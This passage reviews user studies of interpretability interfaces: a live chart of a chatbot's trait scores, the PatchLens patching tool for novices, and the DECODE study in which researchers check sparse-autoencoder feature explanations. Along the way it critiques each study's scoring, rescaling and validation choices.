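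This normalization puts every trait on a scale from 0 to 1, but it can scale the two sides of a trait differently. If s_max is 0.8 and s_min is −0.2, raw scores of 0.2 and −0.2 appear as 25% empathetic and 100% unempathetic, respectively.

The study had 246 participants, who each chatted with the model for ten minutes in two sessions. Nobody saw the display in the first session. In the second, 81 people again saw no scores, 85 saw a chart based only on the chatbot's initial instructions, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message. The updating version also had a panel that traced one trait over the conversation, and flashing cues that marked whichever trait had just changed most. Because some trait always changes most, a change of 0.02 could get the same cue as a change of 0.6.

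After each chat, participants rated the six traits from −10 to +10, and the researchers rescaled these ratings to −1 to 1. Each person's error was the root mean square of the differences between their rescaled ratings and the model's average scores over the conversation. In the first session, errors were about 0.6 to 0.7.

In the second session, people with either display made smaller errors than people with none (d = −0.36), and people with the updating display made smaller errors than people with the fixed one (d = −0.32). Here d measures the difference between group averages in standard deviations, the typical spread among individuals, so both effects are about a third of a standard deviation. The updating display had no significant advantage when the researchers compared ratings with the first or last scores instead of the average. They had chosen the average as the main measure because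 the task was to judge the whole conversation, but they had not registered their hypotheses in advance.

One participant with the updating display asked for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. They ignored the display, saying they could tell from the text whether the AI was honest or toxic. They found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and rated its empathy +1, the highest possible rating. The model's empathy score was negative at every turn and averaged −0.38, so the study counts the rating as a large error. The paper describes the replies as supportive on the surface.

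### Agreement with the display and accuracy about the model

Errors were measured against the same rescaled scores that the displays used. A smaller error therefore shows closer agreement with the display, but not necessarily a better understanding of the model.

Suppose two people find a chatbot equally cold. One has no display and rates its empathy −0.8. The other has seen scores around −0.4 and gives that rating. If the average score is −0.4, the first person's error is 0.4 and the second's is zero, because the second has learned how cold a chatbot with a score of −0.4 seems. People without a display could not learn this, even though the instructions asked everyone to rate each trait's "activation level".

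Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not simply have read the answer off the display, because the task covered the whole conversation and they had to combine information from many turns. This is a good argument against their having copied a single number. But combining the displayed scores gives an average of those scores, so the result is still agreement with the display. The display helped most (d = −0.49) with predictions that people made before the second chat, when the chart was next to the rating form. The researchers treat those predictions mainly as a test of whether people understood the chart.

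To check the scores, the researchers had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write instructions for expressing each trait at ten levels, and compared the levels with the resulting scores. R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits. Three people also rated a sample of 60 instructions, and their ratings differed from the intended levels by about one point out of ten on average. This is good evidence that the scores follow the strength of the instructions, but these checks don't show whether the scores match how people would judge the replies.

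R² also can't show whether zero is in the right place, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change R². The trait vector is defined so that the average empathetic and unempathetic answers lie exactly one unit apart along it, but the formula for s doesn't subtract a baseline, so both could lie anywhere relative to zero. If they were at 0.2 and −0.8, an activation halfway between them would score −0.3, and the display would show the model as unempathetic. The validation therefore supports comparisons between conversations better than it supports the claim that a particular conversation was on the unempathetic side.

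The person who rated empathy +1 may have missed something real, since a model can have an internal state that its text does not reveal. The score may also depend partly on whether the topic is practical. For another participant, the score dropped from slightly positive to −0.65 after a question about retirement savings, and for a third it averaged −0.46 over questions about politics and savings. Three conversations can suggest this explanation but not establish it.

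The participant who asked about retirement savings provides some evidence for the score. This person had the fixed chart, which showed a mildly empathetic model throughout, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy −0.7. The score, which this person could not see, averaged −0.51 over the last nine turns. Independent readers could rate all the conversations without seeing any scores. Their ratings would show how often the score agrees with people who can't see it, and whether the display moves participants' ratings toward the readers' judgments.

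The display may also have limited overconfidence. On a seven-point scale, people without it rated their ability to predict the model 0.41 points higher after the study than before, although their predictions had not improved. People with a display showed no such increase.

### Letting people change what they read

An interface could let people test their reading of a display by changing the model. Lincroft and colleagues developed PatchLens partly because novices asked for this. The thirteen philosophy students in their first workshop, most with little experience of heatmaps, used the logit lens on their own prompts. Nine of the ten who finished found potentially interesting behavior, but they had trouble relating the heatmap to the residual stream or turning one result into a general conclusion. One said the method could "merely point to interesting behavior". Several wanted a way to test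 whether the model used what the lens showed.

PatchLens lets users do this by dragging an activation from one prompt's grid to another's, as in the Eiffel Tower example. The researchers compared it with Transformer Explainer, which teaches how the parts of a small language model work but does not offer patching. They randomly assigned 61 people without a background in AI to one of the two tools and gave them a 13-question test.

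| Result | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

The test did not establish which tool teaches more. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, which is consistent with a large advantage for Transformer Explainer but at most a small one for PatchLens.

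PatchLens users also seemed to overestimate what they had learned. Their self-ratings exceeded their test results on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for the other group. One of the largest gaps was on the difference between a model being confident and being correct.

This comparison depends on another rescaling. To compare ratings from 1 to 5 with percentages of correct answers, Lincroft and colleagues subtracted 1 from the ratings and divided by 4. The PatchLens group's average rating becomes 61%, against 57% correct answers, and the Transformer Explainer group's becomes 57.5%, against 67%. Dividing the ratings by 5 instead would give 69% and 66%, which would make the Transformer Explainer group's self-ratings look almost exactly right instead of too modest. PatchLens users rate themselves higher relative to their results than the other group does under both formulas, but the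 number of topics on which people look overconfident depends on the formula. The researchers describe their rescaling as a way of presenting the data, not as a claim that a rating of 3 means 50% correct.

Pairing a reading with an intervention let novices run patching experiments on a model with 70 billion parameters. Some still struggled, including one who spent a long time on patching and doubted that it had worked. The study can't show whether patching helped people interpret the lens, because no group had the same grid without patching, and the two tools also differed in their tutorials and models. The test covered how language models produce text, not what a lens reading implies. A more direct experiment would give two groups the same grid, let only one patch, and then ask both to predict the effects of new patches.

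### Interpretability researchers as readers

Professional overseers may read displays differently from novices. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *DECODE*. They observed three interpretability researchers whose task was to check automatically generated explanations for 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Gemma-2-9B. For each feature they inspected, the researchers saw example texts shaded by the feature's activation, explanations written by language models, and scores for how well those explanations fit.

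The researchers sorted features into five categories, such as "well explained" or "noisy" (active on texts with nothing in common). Each researcher spent about two hours judging 138 to 168 features or pairs of features by hand, and software extended their judgments to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with reference labels for 233 features. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the five categories.

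| Source of the labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Explanation scores alone | 0.36 |
| One researcher, with labels extended by software | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One researcher, hand labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| All three researchers combined | 0.62 |

The automatic scores were especially poor at finding noisy features. Only 10% of these features were scored as noisy and 58% were scored as well explained, so a high score often gave false reassurance. The researchers identified 67% to 87% of noisy features in their own labels, but they also rejected more good explanations than the scores did.

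The reference labels are a careful opinion rather than established fact, because one of the study's authors chose them after consulting a language model's suggestions. The 233 features are the ones that at least one researcher had labeled by hand, so the combined result of 0.62 measures hand labels alone and doesn't show how well three people could cover all 16,384 features.

The researchers gave little weight to the numbers. One disregarded the scores, another said they had little influence, and the third checked them but never changed a judgment because of them. The automatic summaries did influence the third researcher, who read them before the example texts and later changed three labels to "well explained". Kim and colleagues attribute these changes to anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first information one sees. In one of these cases, however, the summary was the word "missing"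 and the researcher had found phrases such as "citation omitted" in the examples, so the change may have been correct. Kim and colleagues recommend showing the examples before the summary so that readers form their own view first.

These researchers examined a fixed set of features and did not have to respond to alerts or decide whether to stop a running system. Their results show that experts can find faults that automatic scores miss, but do not show how well experts would do so under time pressure or when nearly every alert is false.
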